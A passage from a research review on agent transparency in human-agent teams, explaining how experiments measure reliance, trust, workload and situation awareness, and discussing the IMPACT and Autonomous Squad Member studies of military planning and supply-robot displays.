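The committee draws a related distinction between display transparency, which gives the operator a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, and explainability, which provides backward-looking information about the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation. The committee thinks operators in fast-moving situations will rely mainly on the display when they decide, while explanations will mostly improve their understanding of the system for later decisions. When operators have time to read explanations, both can affect the current decision.

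The boundary between transparency and explainability is less clear than the definitions suggest. "Drone A has only a daylight camera" is an explanation because it gives a reason for a choice the agent has already made, but it is also part of the display because the operator reads it before approving the launch. The committee accepts that a system can give an explanation with a recommendation or before it. SAT Level 2 falls in this overlap. Verhagen (2026) treats the definition of agent transparency and explainability as a research question in a dissertation on human-agent teams.

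The distinction matters more when the agent has learned from data. A rule-based planner can report the rule it applied, as the early medical program MYCIN did by tracing its chain of reasoning. A neural network trained on past missions may contain no rule about radar and fog. A separate tool might report that visibility contributed most to the choice of Drone B and distance less. The operator would then know which inputs mattered, but not whether the network would choose Drone A if the fog lifted. The National Academies committee says that a deep causal explanation of such systems may not be possible, and that the real decision may be when to use them at all.

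The argument for explaining learned models anyway is that operators will otherwise have nothing to check a recommendation against, and their general knowledge of the system will be out of date. But explanations can raise trust without improving judgement. The committee cites studies in which explanations risked over-reliance even when they gave no meaningful new information. Form can matter as much as content, since a system that talks "like a pilot" may gain a pilot's credibility whatever it says. A military agent may also have to withhold its real reason for a choice, for example if it chose Drone B because of classified intelligence. The committee found that nobody yet knows how such omissions affect people.

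Much of the research has come from computer science. *Explain yourself*, a Linköping University project on transparency for end users, repeats the criticism that this research concentrates on building explanations and neglects how people interpret them. An officer can receive an accurate explanation of a network and still be unable to decide between two drones.

### Where transparency lies

These accounts also disagree about what kind of thing transparency is, and the disagreement affects what an experiment should measure.

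One account treats transparency as a property of the display. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) describes a long-held principle that the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities or effects should be directly observable in the interface. An experimenter can build two screens, confirm which items each contains, and compare how people perform with them. This account is practical because a designer can specify a screen and a buyer can inspect it. But it would count a screen as transparent even if nobody read it, or if it showed the age of the fog report in small print.

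Bhaskara instead defines transparency as the operator's awareness of the agent's behaviour, reliability and intention. Transparency is then an outcome that the researcher has to measure, with questions such as "Which drone would the agent send if the fog lifted?" The questions need correct answers, because people can feel that they understand an agent when they don't. This definition fits Miller's proposal, since training can produce awareness without any display. It also makes the claim that transparency improves situation awareness nearly true by definition, and the same screen would be transparent to a veteran but not to a recruit.

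On a third view, transparency is a relation between the two. Chen and colleagues come close to this view when they define transparency as a quality of the interface but judge it by whether an operator can comprehend the agent. Lyons and Havig write of shared awareness and shared intent, and Holder, Huang and colleagues, in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, want people and agents to understand one another's capabilities and limits. An experiment based on this view should test the same display with novices and trained operators, with and without time pressure, and record whether they understand the agent and can correct it. The relational view best explains why a screen can help one operator and not another. Its drawback is that a poor result could come from the screen, the training or the controls.

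Researchers can reduce that problem by measuring each part separately. Suppose an operator approves Drone B after the fog has lifted. If the screen did not show the age of the report, the remedy is a new line of text. If the operator overlooked the age, the remedy is a better layout or more training. If the operator noticed it but had no way to make the agent plan again, the remedy is a new control. A count of wrong acceptances would be the same in all three cases.

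## How experiments measure reliance, trust and workload

Most experiments on agent transparency record whether each of the agent's recommendations was right and whether the operator followed it. In their 2014 report, Chen and colleagues combined these two measures to get four main outcomes.

| | Operator accepts | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is right | Correct acceptance (hit) | Wrong rejection (miss) |
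| Agent is wrong | Wrong acceptance (false alarm) | Correct rejection |

The terms in brackets come from signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people tell two kinds of event apart. The "signal" here is a correct recommendation, so a false alarm means that the operator accepted bad advice, not that a sensor raised an alarm. A transparent display is meant to help operators both accept good advice and reject bad advice, so an experiment that reports only correct acceptances or only correct rejections has tested half of its purpose.

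Filling in the table requires knowing whether the agent was right. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides this in advance. In the convoy experiments by Wright and colleagues, the agent suggested six detours in each of three missions, and two of the six were wrong. Participants could catch the errors by reading messages in which their command reported whether a hazard on the original route was real or had cleared. On a real mission, an operator who rejects a route may never find out whether it was safe.

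### Better judgement or more agreement

A display can help operators tell good advice from bad, or it can simply make them readier to accept whatever the agent proposes. Signal detection theory has a separate number for each effect. If H is the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts, and F is the share of wrong ones, then:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- bias: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

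The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The theory assumes that recommendations vary in how sound they look to the operator, that correct ones look sounder on average, and that the operator accepts any that look sounder than some cut-off. Sensitivity is the difference between how sound correct and wrong recommendations look on average. If it is 0, the operator accepts correct and wrong ones equally often. Bias depends on where the operator puts the cut-off. It is negative for operators who lean towards accepting and positive for those who lean towards rejecting.

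In an invented example, an agent makes 80 recommendations, 50 correct and 30 wrong, to operators using three different displays. A decision counts as correct if the operator accepts correct advice or rejects wrong advice.

| Display | Correct advice accepted (of 50) | Wrong advice accepted (of 30) | All advice accepted (of 80) | Right decisions (of 80) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42 | 15 | 57 | 57 | 0.99 | −0.50 |
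| Better discrimination | 45 | 9 | 54 | 66 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Mere persuasion | 46 | 20 | 66 | 56 | 0.97 | −0.92 |

At baseline, H is 42/50, or 0.84, and F is 15/30, or 0.50, so d′ is 0.99 − 0 = 0.99. With the display that improves discrimination, operators make nine more right decisions, although they agree with the agent slightly less often. With the persuasive display, they accept four more correct recommendations and five more wrong ones, so agreement rises by nine and right decisions fall by one. Their sensitivity hardly changes, but their bias shifts well towards acceptance. A researcher who measured only agreement would choose the persuasive display, although it produces the fewest right decisions of the three.

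*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people making decisions with AI advice. Eight of them measured how often people agreed with the AI, but the review notes that this figure does not show whether people were right to agree.

Persuasion can still be useful if the agent is accurate enough. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, built a signal detection model of advice-taking in which leaning towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can worsen them when the AI is less accurate. In the example above, suppose the agent were right 76 times out of 80 and operators accepted good and bad advice at the same rates as before. The persuasive display would then raise the number of right decisions from about 66 to about 71. Whether that is worth having depends on how serious each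 kind of mistake is. If a wrong rejection delays a convoy by ten minutes and a wrong acceptance sends it into an ambush, the total number of right decisions is a poor guide, and experimenters need to report the two errors separately.

Sensitivity is also a rough measure when there are few errors to catch. Each participant in the convoy experiments faced only six wrong recommendations. Someone who rejected all six would have an F of 0, for which z is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of trials. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this remedy for a different problem, telling AI teammates from human ones. With twelve correct and six wrong recommendations, a perfect participant then scores a d′ of about 3.2, and a single wrong acceptance lowers it to about 2.6. Wright and colleagues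 instead reported counts of wrong acceptances. They calculated d′ for how well participants spotted threats on the vehicles' cameras, not for how well they judged the agent's advice.

### What the operator would have decided alone

An operator who accepts a correct recommendation may have been about to do the same thing anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the point that nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. Some recent experiments therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise. Two measures follow from this procedure:

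- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

This example uses the baseline display again and assumes that the operator always chooses between two routes. When the recommendation was correct, the operator had already picked the same route in 35 of 50 cases and switched to it in 7 of the other 15. Relative AI reliance is therefore 7 out of 15, or 47 per cent, although the operator accepted 84 per cent of the correct advice. When the recommendation was wrong, the operator's own initial choice was also wrong in 10 of 30 cases. It was right in the other 20, and the operator kept it in 15 of them, so relative self-reliance is 75 per cent.

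Berger and colleagues calculated rates of this kind from ten sets of data on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer in only 34 per cent of cases where it was right and kept their own in 80 per cent of cases where it was wrong. Those rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so these people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and also leaned towards rejecting it. Military researchers worry mostly about the opposite bias. One possible reason is that people could form their own view in most of these tasks, whereas a busy operator may see the agent's plan before considering any other.

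The two-step procedure, in which operators decide before seeing the agent's advice, is poorly suited to a control station. An operator who must plan a route before seeing the agent's route saves no time by having an agent. Deciding first may also change how people treat the advice. Raees and Papangelis found that techniques that make people think before accepting advice tended to improve reliance, so the procedure could make a display look safer than it would be in use.

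Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure reliance. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that counted over-reliance and under-reliance in people's final decisions, ten that used the relative measures, and two that assessed whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed people's decisions. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices.

### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), also published as a journal article in 2000. They wanted to base the scale on data rather than on a theory of trust. Seven graduate students in linguistics or English helped them compile a list of 96 words. Another 120 people rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust, and 30 more compared the 30 strongest words in pairs. The researchers then grouped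 words with similar meanings and used the groups to write twelve statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I can trust the system". Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7. Experimenters usually reverse the scores of the five negative statements and combine all twelve into one score.

Reversing the scores assumes that distrust is the opposite of trust. Jian and colleagues had evidence for this, since the words people rated closest to trust in machines were also rated furthest from distrust, with a correlation of −0.95. But their participants rated words rather than a machine they had used. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, asked 270 people to apply the statements from the finished scale to AI systems described in short stories. The positive statements formed one group and the negative statements another, so a single score may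 average two different attitudes.

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings. The skew is a bigger problem when researchers treat a score of 5 out of 7 as evidence that operators trust an agent than when they compare two displays, because it may affect both displays. The survey's last statement, "I am familiar with the system", is a separate problem for transparency research, because a display that explains more may raise agreement with it, and so the trust score, even if the explanation reveals that the agent performs poorly.

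Scores on the questionnaire do vary with how well a system works. In the same experiment by McGrath and colleagues, people who read about a self-driving car that performed well gave it an average of 4.55, against 2.95 for one that performed badly. Scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendations. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because no one had to act on the advice, and people who have just written that they can trust a system will probably also write that they would follow it.

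Trust scores can be higher even when trust is less well calibrated. Suppose researchers test two displays, each with one agent that is right 90 per cent of the time and another that is right 60 per cent of the time. Operators rate their trust in the two agents at 5.5 and 5.3 out of 7 with the first display, and at 5.4 and 3.9 with the second. Average trust is higher with the first display, but trust is better calibrated with the second because it falls much more for the less reliable agent. This comparison shows only that trust moves in the right direction, because nobody knows what score an agent with 60 per cent reliability deserves. Researchers could avoid that difficulty by asking operators to predict how many of the agent's next ten recommendations will be right and comparing the predictions with the results.

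A twelve-statement questionnaire takes long enough to answer that experimenters tend to give it only once, at the end, so it can't record that an operator trusted the agent in the first mission and doubted it in the third. McGrath and colleagues propose a three-statement version that researchers could repeat during a task, but it would still measure trust rather than reliance. In the first convoy experiment, the group that accepted wrong advice least often also gave the agent the lowest trust scores. A researcher with only the questionnaire might have called that group's display a failure, but doubt was reasonable because the agent was wrong a third of the time.

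### Workload

Experimenters most often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). The operator rates six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well the task went. In the full version, the operator also compares these in all fifteen possible pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times the operator picks an item is its weight. If someone rates mental demand at 80 out of 100 and picks it five times, it contributes 80 × 5 ÷ 15, or about 27 points, to the overall score.

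The overall workload score can conceal offsetting changes. A display that explains the agent's reasoning may add mental demand but reduce frustration. Operators also rate their workload from memory. Wright and colleagues gave the questionnaire after three missions of about half an hour each, so an operator who was overwhelmed for twenty seconds at each decision, when workload may matter most, but comfortable otherwise might report moderate workload.

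Response time measures the decision itself but is hard to interpret. An operator may answer quickly because the display is clear or because they have stopped checking. Wright and colleagues treated fast acceptance of wrong advice as a possible sign of complacency, reasoning that reading and weighing an explanation should take longer. Their simulation paused after a participant acknowledged a suggestion and waited for the answer, so they measured response times when there was no penalty for delay.

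Eye trackers record workload continuously without interrupting the operator. Pupils widen with mental effort but also respond to lighting and angle of view. Long fixations, in which the eye rests on one point, can mean that someone is thinking hard or daydreaming. Equipment also fails, and the first convoy experiment had complete eye data for only 36 of its 60 participants. Still, a tracker can show whether an operator looked at the relevant message before accepting a bad route, which would help distinguish a failure to check from a misjudgement.

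A secondary task measures how much capacity the operator has left. In the convoy experiments, participants also had to watch camera feeds and click on threats. If they miss more threats with a new display, it is probably taking up attention they need elsewhere. But operators choose how to divide their attention, and one under pressure may keep up with the cameras by accepting the agent's routes without reading them. Performance on the secondary task would then look normal.

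These measures can disagree even when all of them are valid, because a person's overall sense of effort, momentary strain and spare capacity for other work are different things. In an earlier study with the same agent, Wright and colleagues used eye tracking and found differences in workload that participants' own ratings had missed. If NASA-TLX ratings alone show no increase in workload, that is therefore weak evidence that a display adds none.

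### Situation awareness

The standard method for measuring situation awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions, then checks the answers against the simulation's records. In the harbour example, the experimenter might ask where Drone B is (perception), why Drone A is unsuitable (comprehension), and whether Drone B will arrive before the boat does (projection).

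Critics object that freezing the task interrupts it and that blanking the screens turns the questions into a memory test. An operator who knows where to find the fuel level has little need to memorise it. The alternative is to ask questions while the task continues. Wright and colleagues put 18 questions into each mission, six for each of Endsley's levels, and presented them as requests from the participants' command for information. This is closer to real work, since commanders do ask such questions, but answering adds to the operator's load, and a question about a hazard may alert the operator to one they had missed.

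With either method, the choice of questions can favour the display that shows more information. If one screen gives Drone B's arrival time and the other does not, asking for the arrival time mostly tests whether people can read it off the screen. A fairer question would be one that neither screen answers directly, such as whether the plan would still work if the boat doubled its speed.

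## Choosing between plans for a team of unmanned vehicles

Laboratory experiments for IMPACT provide some of the most direct evidence on whether a display helps operators both accept good advice and reject bad advice. In IMPACT, a base-defence project, an operator assigns vehicles by calling plays. Army researchers and their colleagues asked college students to approve or overrule a simulated planning agent, and varied how much of the agent's reasoning, predictions and uncertainty the screen showed.

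### A recommended plan and a backup

Each participant directed six unmanned vehicles (two aircraft, two ground vehicles and two boats) for a simulated commander. Before each mission arrived, the participant monitored the vehicles and received four intelligence messages, only two of which were relevant to the coming decision. A message might contain a patrol's report, news of a vehicle's condition or an instruction from the commander. The agent then recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a backup, and the participant chose between them.

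Plan A was better in five of every eight missions. In the other three, Plan B was better because of information the agent did not have. Suppose the agent recommends its fastest aircraft to search for an intruder, but the operator has just learned from a message that the commander would prefer a slower search that covers the whole perimeter. The agent's choice would have been right under the old instruction, but the agent has not received the new one.

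All the agent's mistakes therefore came from missing information, not from misread sensors or faulty calculations. Transparency should help most with this kind of mistake, because the operator already knows the missing fact and only needs to see that the plan doesn't account for it.

A participant who always approved Plan A without reading anything would make the right decision in five out of eight missions. A display is useful only if it helps people beat that score.

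Every participant worked through three blocks of eight missions, with a different display in each block. The researchers recorded each decision and how long it took, and after each block they asked about workload, trust and how usable the interface was.

### The first experiment

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, compared three displays:

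- The Level 1 display gave only the basic plan, such as an order to search a particular sector.
- The Level 1+2 display added the agent's reasons for recommending Plan A. A text box listed them, and a pie chart had wedges of different sizes and colours for factors such as speed and coverage.
- The Level 1+2+3 display added projections, including their uncertainty. A wedge or a vehicle's icon became see-through when the agent was unsure about it, and a line of text gave the reason, for example that fog might affect speed.

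Bhaskara reports how often participants accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice with the second and third displays, and how much the second display improved these rates over the first. The Level 1 rates below are the second display's rates minus those improvements. The last two columns are calculated from the average rates.

| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions (of 8) | d′ |
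|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 76% | 55% | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| Level 1+2 | 87% | 67% | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Level 1+2+3 | 89% | 81% | 6.9 | 2.1 |

With the basic display, participants did barely better than they would have by approving every plan. Showing the agent's reasons added almost one correct decision per block, and showing its projections and uncertainty as well added about another half a decision.

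Participants improved because they became better at telling correct advice from wrong. Their sensitivity (d′), which measures this ability, more than doubled between the first display and the third. They accepted Plan A in about five missions out of eight with every display, so measuring agreement alone would have shown almost no effect.

Showing the agent's reasons significantly improved both correct acceptance and correct rejection of its plans. The third display, which added uncertainty information, significantly raised correct rejection again, from 67 to 81 per cent, but the 2-point rise in correct acceptance was not significant. Bhaskara concludes that the uncertainty information prompted operators to question the agent and overrule it when it was wrong. It does not seem to have made them suspicious of every plan, since they did not reject more of the good ones.

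The third display introduced uncertainty together with projections, so either could have been responsible. If the agent flagged more doubts when Plan A was wrong, participants could also have treated the flags as a hint without working through the plan. A real planner could not be relied on to give such hints, because the commander's instructions may have changed without the planner being updated.

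### Trust, workload and time in the first experiment

Mercado and colleagues measured trust by adapting Jian and colleagues' questionnaire to ask separately about four things an agent does: gathering information, analysing it, suggesting decisions and carrying them out. They examined the answers about analysis and suggestions, the two functions the experiment concerned. Trust in the agent's analysis did not differ between displays. The researchers had expected this because the supporting information on the screen was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Trust in the agent's suggestions was higher with the Level 1+2+3 display than with the basic one.

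These comparisons used answers from the first block only, so the scores for each display came from different people. This kept previously seen displays from influencing the answers, but it lost the main advantage of having every participant use all three.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes trust as best calibrated with the fullest display, meaning that participants followed the agent when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong. This behavior is evidence about reliance, but the questionnaire cannot show that trust became better calibrated, because the agent was right five times in eight with every display.

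Mercado and colleagues found no increase in response time or in workload, whether participants rated their workload themselves or it was measured objectively. They contrast this with earlier research in which transparency improved performance but increased response time and workload. For example, Helldin and colleagues found in 2014 that information about a sensor's accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets, but increased their workload and the time they took.

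Participants also rated the interface on the System Usability Scale, a ten-statement questionnaire about how efficient, effective and satisfying a system is to use. Both fuller displays scored higher than the basic one and did not differ from each other.

### The second experiment

A follow-up experiment showed uncertainty in a separate display. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) conclude in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* that greater transparency improved performance and trust calibration without significantly increasing workload, but that participants took longer to decide.

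Participants both accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice significantly more often with the fullest display than with Levels 1 and 2 alone, so they were judging the plans better rather than simply agreeing more often. However, Bhaskara notes that an early account of the experiment left out the full statistics, so that account does not show how large the improvement was.

Descriptions of what the participants saw also differ. Bhaskara and the 2018 paper both describe a first display with Levels 1 and 2, a second that added projections, and a third that added uncertainty (+U). The 2020 article instead lists basic information alone, then basic information with reasoning, then both with uncertainty. If these are accounts of the same experiment, they disagree about whether the sparsest display already explained the agent's choice. If it did, the experiment measures the benefit of adding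 information to an explanation, but if it didn't, much of the benefit could come from the explanation itself.

Even on the first account, the experiment does not isolate the effect of uncertainty on decisions, because the significant difference the researchers describe is between the first and last displays, which differ in both projections and uncertainty.

### The most useful display was the least liked

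Participants found the interface most usable when it showed projections without uncertainty, and least usable when it showed both projections and uncertainty. They trusted the agent's analysis most when the interface showed uncertainty, but trusted its suggestions most when uncertainty was left out. They made their best decisions when uncertainty was shown.

One explanation is that people dislike reading doubts about a plan they have to approve, even if the doubts help them. Each of the agent's statements gave an unknown, such as how long a search would take, and then the agent's assumption about it, such as that the missing man would be found quickly. An operator who reads such a statement has one more thing to check before approving the plan.

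The wording or layout may also have been at fault. The interface showed uncertainty in both text and graphics, and the researchers did not compare the two statistically, so people may have disliked only one of them. Either way, a designer who only asked users which screen they preferred would probably have removed the information that accompanied the best decisions.

### Why response times rose only in the second experiment

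The researchers attribute the longer response times to the extra reading, but participants in the first experiment also had more to read and were not slower. At least two other differences could have contributed.

The researchers changed the interface between the two experiments. In the first, they conveyed the agent's reasoning with text, a pie chart and the appearance of the vehicles on the map. In the second, they moved most of it to a separate panel below the map, where participants read statements and compared the plans on sliding bars that rated each plan on time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. The fullest display had separate statements for reasoning, projections and uncertainty. Participants had to look back and forth between the panel and the map.

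The two experiments may also have differed in how much their most basic displays explained. In the first, participants with the basic display had to work out for themselves why the agent preferred Plan A. An explanation took time to read but could have saved them about as much time in thinking. In the second, the most basic display may already have contained the explanation, in which case more information could only add reading time. This account is wrong if, as the 2020 article says, that display contained no reasoning.

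An experiment that showed the same information in both layouts could separate these possibilities. Until then, the first result does not establish that transparency takes no extra time, nor the second that it always does.

A slower decision is not necessarily worse if the operator spends the extra time comparing Plan A with the commander's latest message. Stowers and colleagues regard the delay as a small loss of efficiency. Whether it is acceptable depends on the mission.

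### An agent that praises or criticises

In a third experiment, reported in *Effects Of Agent Transparency And Communication Framing On Human-Agent Teaming* (2017), Wohleber, Stowers and colleagues varied the agent's transparency and whether it praised or criticised the operator's plan. The critical agent earned more trust and better ratings at both levels of transparency. The effect was strongest when the agent revealed little about its reasoning.

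Perhaps operators take criticism as a sign that the agent has examined the plan, whereas praise could be automatic. Operators who can read the agent's reasons can better judge whether it has examined the plan, while those who can't have little except its tone to judge by. A designer could therefore raise trust in an opaque agent by making it more critical, without helping operators notice its mistakes.

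### What students choosing between two plans can show

An experiment is more sensitive when each participant uses every display, because researchers can compare the same person's decisions across displays instead of comparing different people, some of whom read more carefully than others. Varying the order of the displays between participants should keep practice and tiredness from favouring any one display overall.

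Participants carry what they learn from one block to the next. Someone who learns from the fullest display that the agent weighs speed against coverage can look for the same trade-off when the next display shows only the plan. This would make the displays seem more alike than they are. Questionnaire ratings could instead exaggerate the differences, because people who have seen all three displays can guess what the researchers are interested in and rate the fuller ones more highly.

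Each person also saw only three wrong recommendations per display. The rise in correct rejections from 67 to 81 per cent in the first experiment therefore amounts to about 0.4 more correct rejections per person. Averaging over many participants can show an improvement, but three chances are too few to show which individuals benefited.

Because the agent was wrong in three missions out of eight, participants had good reason to check every plan. An operator whose agent is wrong once in fifty missions has much less reason to do so, and may stop reading the explanations. These experiments kept the error rate constant, so they cannot show whether the benefit would persist with a more reliable agent.

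The researchers used a simulated agent, so they could change the display without changing the advice, which makes the comparison fair. The simulation also meant that the explanations were accurate and matched the recommendation. The results therefore show what people can do with good explanations, but not whether a working planner could produce them during a mission or how people would respond to mistaken ones.

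Students can show whether someone with little training can understand a screen, but they have no experience of interpreting a commander's orders. A trained officer might notice the conflict between Plan A and the latest message without the agent's help, so the display would add less, or might make better use of the same information. Nationality may also matter. Chen describes research on a planning agent with participants from the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. The effect of transparency on whether they followed the agent's recommendations depended on their culture. Taiwanese participants, for instance, were more inclined to accept recommendations from an opaque agent.

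Choosing between only two plans made it unusually safe to overrule the agent. Whenever Plan A was wrong, Plan B was right, so a participant who noticed a problem with Plan A did not have to work out a solution. By contrast, an operator using the IMPACT control station, which was built for trained military personnel, can ask the agent for more of its rationale and change the constraints behind a plan. These changes can fix a bad plan or produce a worse one.

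## Following a supply robot with an infantry squad

The students in the IMPACT experiments sat at a screen with a plan to approve. The Autonomous Squad Member project designed displays for soldiers on foot, who have to watch the ground, the rest of the squad and anywhere an enemy might hide, and may have only a second or two to look at a display. The project's robot is a simulated mule that carries the squad's supplies and finds its own way to a rally point.

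*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) begins with an imagined patrol. A small display on a soldier's body armour flashes. The soldier looks down and learns that mortar fire recently hit the path ahead, but that a rock ledge protects another path. The soldier waves the squad towards the protected path, but doesn't approve or reject anything the robot does. Participants in the experiments were in much the same position, which limits what the results can show about reliance.

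### Reading the robot at a glance

The mule uses information about its surroundings, the results of its past actions, its remaining resources and what its human teammates seem to be doing. From this, its software ranks competing motivators, such as finishing the mission and staying fit for the next one. It then selects an action, such as moving forward, going around an obstacle or seeking cover, and predicts how this will affect the mule's resources.

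The "at a glance" module, in the upper left corner of the display, follows the same order. One icon represents the robot's plan, another the motivator behind it, and others the predicted outcome, including resource use and time to the destination. The designers tested the icons with users. The rest of the display shows the robot's location, its current resources and what it has perceived around it.

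Suppose the robot leaves the squad's track. A soldier might see an icon for a detour, another for saving resources, and a prediction that the robot will save battery but arrive ten minutes late. If the squad can spare the battery but not the ten minutes, the soldier can see that the robot has the wrong priority. The icons are quick to read because they leave out detail. The module shows only the top motivator, so the soldier can't tell whether time mattered almost as much as saving resources or hardly at all.

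### Three groups of students

Boyce and colleagues tested an earlier display without this module. They divided 45 college students into three groups of 15 and asked them to watch the robot travel along a set path in six scenarios.

- The status group saw four icons for the robot's perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications. Each was green, yellow or red.
- The reasoning group also saw coloured zones on the map. Red zones marked possible enemy shelling, jamming or difficult terrain, and green ones marked supporting fire, clear communications or easy ground.
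- The projection group saw all of this, plus a second set of icons for the resources the robot expected to have left at the end. Faded zones meant that the robot was uncertain about them.

The students repeatedly answered eight questions about the robot and its route. The first column of figures below averages results from the four questions that the researchers used to compare all three groups. The trust questionnaire had eleven statements and a maximum score of 77.

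| Group | Shared questions answered correctly | "Why were the resources reduced?" | Trust before → after | Workload (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 78% | 31% | 54.6 → 52.7 | 38 |
| Reasoning | 78% | 86% | 57.2 → 60.7 | 37 |
| Projection | 76% | 79% | 61.5 → 60.1 | 41 |

The groups scored almost the same on the shared questions. A test that combined the four questions showed a significant difference among the groups, but none of the follow-up comparisons was significant, and average scores did not rise with the amount of information.

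The large gap on the question about why resources fell comes mostly from the study's design. The status group's screen did not show the hazards, so their correct answer was "I don't know". Boyce and colleagues considered this unfair and left such questions out of the three-group comparison. The reasoning and projection groups did not differ significantly on the questions both could answer.

Workload did not differ significantly either, whether students rated it during or after a scenario. But the students only watched and answered questions, so the result is weak evidence about the workload of a soldier who is also looking for an ambush.

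Trust rose only in the reasoning group. The overall pattern was just significant (p = 0.045), but no comparison between individual groups was. Even before the groups had watched the robot do anything, the projection group's trust was about 7 points higher than the status group's, a gap twice the size of the reasoning group's rise. A second questionnaire, about how much of the time the robot would act as it should, showed no significant effect. The result is therefore weak evidence that explaining the robot's situation builds trust, and Boyce and colleagues say the study is best treated as a pilot.

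The students' answers about which parts of the display they found useful are more informative. In the reasoning group, 11 of 15 named the zones. In the projection group, 12 named the current status icons, 3 named the zones, and nobody named the predicted resources or the faded zones. Boyce and colleagues suggest that people who received more information than they needed fell back on the basic display.

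That explanation fits the predicted resources better than the zones. The projection group correctly answered 89 per cent of questions about how many hazard zones were visible, about the same as the reasoning group, so they must have been reading the zones even if few said so. But none of the eight questions was directly about what would happen next, so students had no reason to look at the predictions, and the experiment had little chance of detecting a benefit if they did.

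### Four displays and a second task

Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, gave their 60 participants more to do. They watched the robot's display while looking for threats in a virtual environment. Each person used all four versions of the display, in an order that varied between participants.

The Level 1 version showed the robot's location, goal and resources. It also showed what the robot perceived of its surroundings and the squad, and the strongest current influence on its reasoning. The Level 1+2 version added the top motivator, such as time or resources, and the Level 1+2+3 version added predictions. The last version also showed uncertainty.

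*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that participants understood the robot's reasons better with Levels 1+2+3 than with Levels 1+2. They also predicted its future state better with Levels 1+2+3 than with either simpler display, and trusted it more. Their knowledge of its current state did not differ between displays. The effects were modest, with eta squared (roughly the share of variation in scores that the display accounts for) of .061 and .066 for awareness and .097 for trust.

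Some of the improvement in prediction may have come from reading the answer off the screen, since only the fuller displays showed predictions. This explains the improvement in understanding less well, because the Level 1+2 display already showed the motivator. A motivator may be easier to interpret beside its expected result. For example, a "time" icon could mean that the robot is hurrying or that it has time to spare, and a predicted early arrival would show which.

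Even the simplest display revealed some of the robot's reasoning, because it showed the strongest influence on the robot's decision. Adding the motivator may therefore have given participants less new information than the step from Level 1 to Level 2 suggests. The two studies also classify information differently. Boyce and colleagues treated hazards on the map as Level 2 because they help explain what happens to the robot, whereas the later study treated what the robot perceived around it as Level 1. Readers therefore cannot combine the two sets of results level by level to find out which level helps most.

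*Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*, a 2016 conference paper, likewise reports that trust and awareness were highest when the robot showed its predictions along with its actions and reasons. Bhaskara's review of the 2016 work instead attributes the rise in trust to the robot's reasoning. The later results support the emphasis on predictions, since participants trusted the robot significantly more when predictions were included (Levels 1+2+3) than when they were not (Levels 1+2).

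Selkowitz and colleagues found no difference between the displays in workload or perceived usability. They did find more "cognitive processing" with the fuller displays, so participants may have thought harder about the extra information without rating the task as more demanding. That would be a good outcome for someone with attention to spare, but for a soldier it matters whether the extra thought takes attention away from watching for threats, which a workload rating can't show.

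### Uncertainty about hazards rather than outcomes

Adding uncertainty information did not improve awareness further. Trust fell slightly, but not significantly. Bhaskara suggests that too much information may overwhelm operators. The squad robot results give little support to that explanation, because reported workload did not rise.

The type of uncertainty on the screen is a more likely reason. The shaded auras marked uncertainty in what the robot had perceived, whereas the SAT model places uncertainty in the robot's projections. Participants could see that the robot's perception of a hazard was uncertain, but not how uncertain its arrival time was. Because the experiment tested only uncertainty about Level 1 information, it can't show whether people would benefit from a predicted arrival time of "20 to 40 minutes" instead of "30 minutes".

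Participants also had no decisions that depended on the uncertainty. According to the 2018 paper, the task may not have required this information. In the second IMPACT experiment, participants made their best decisions when the display included uncertainty, and they could respond to a doubtful assumption by choosing the other plan. Participants watching the mule could only note that a hazard might not be where the icon was. The same aura could matter a great deal to a soldier about to walk past that hazard.

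The study by Boyce and colleagues can't fill the gap because its projection group received faded zones and predicted resources together. Any benefit or harm could have come from either.

### When the robot makes mistakes

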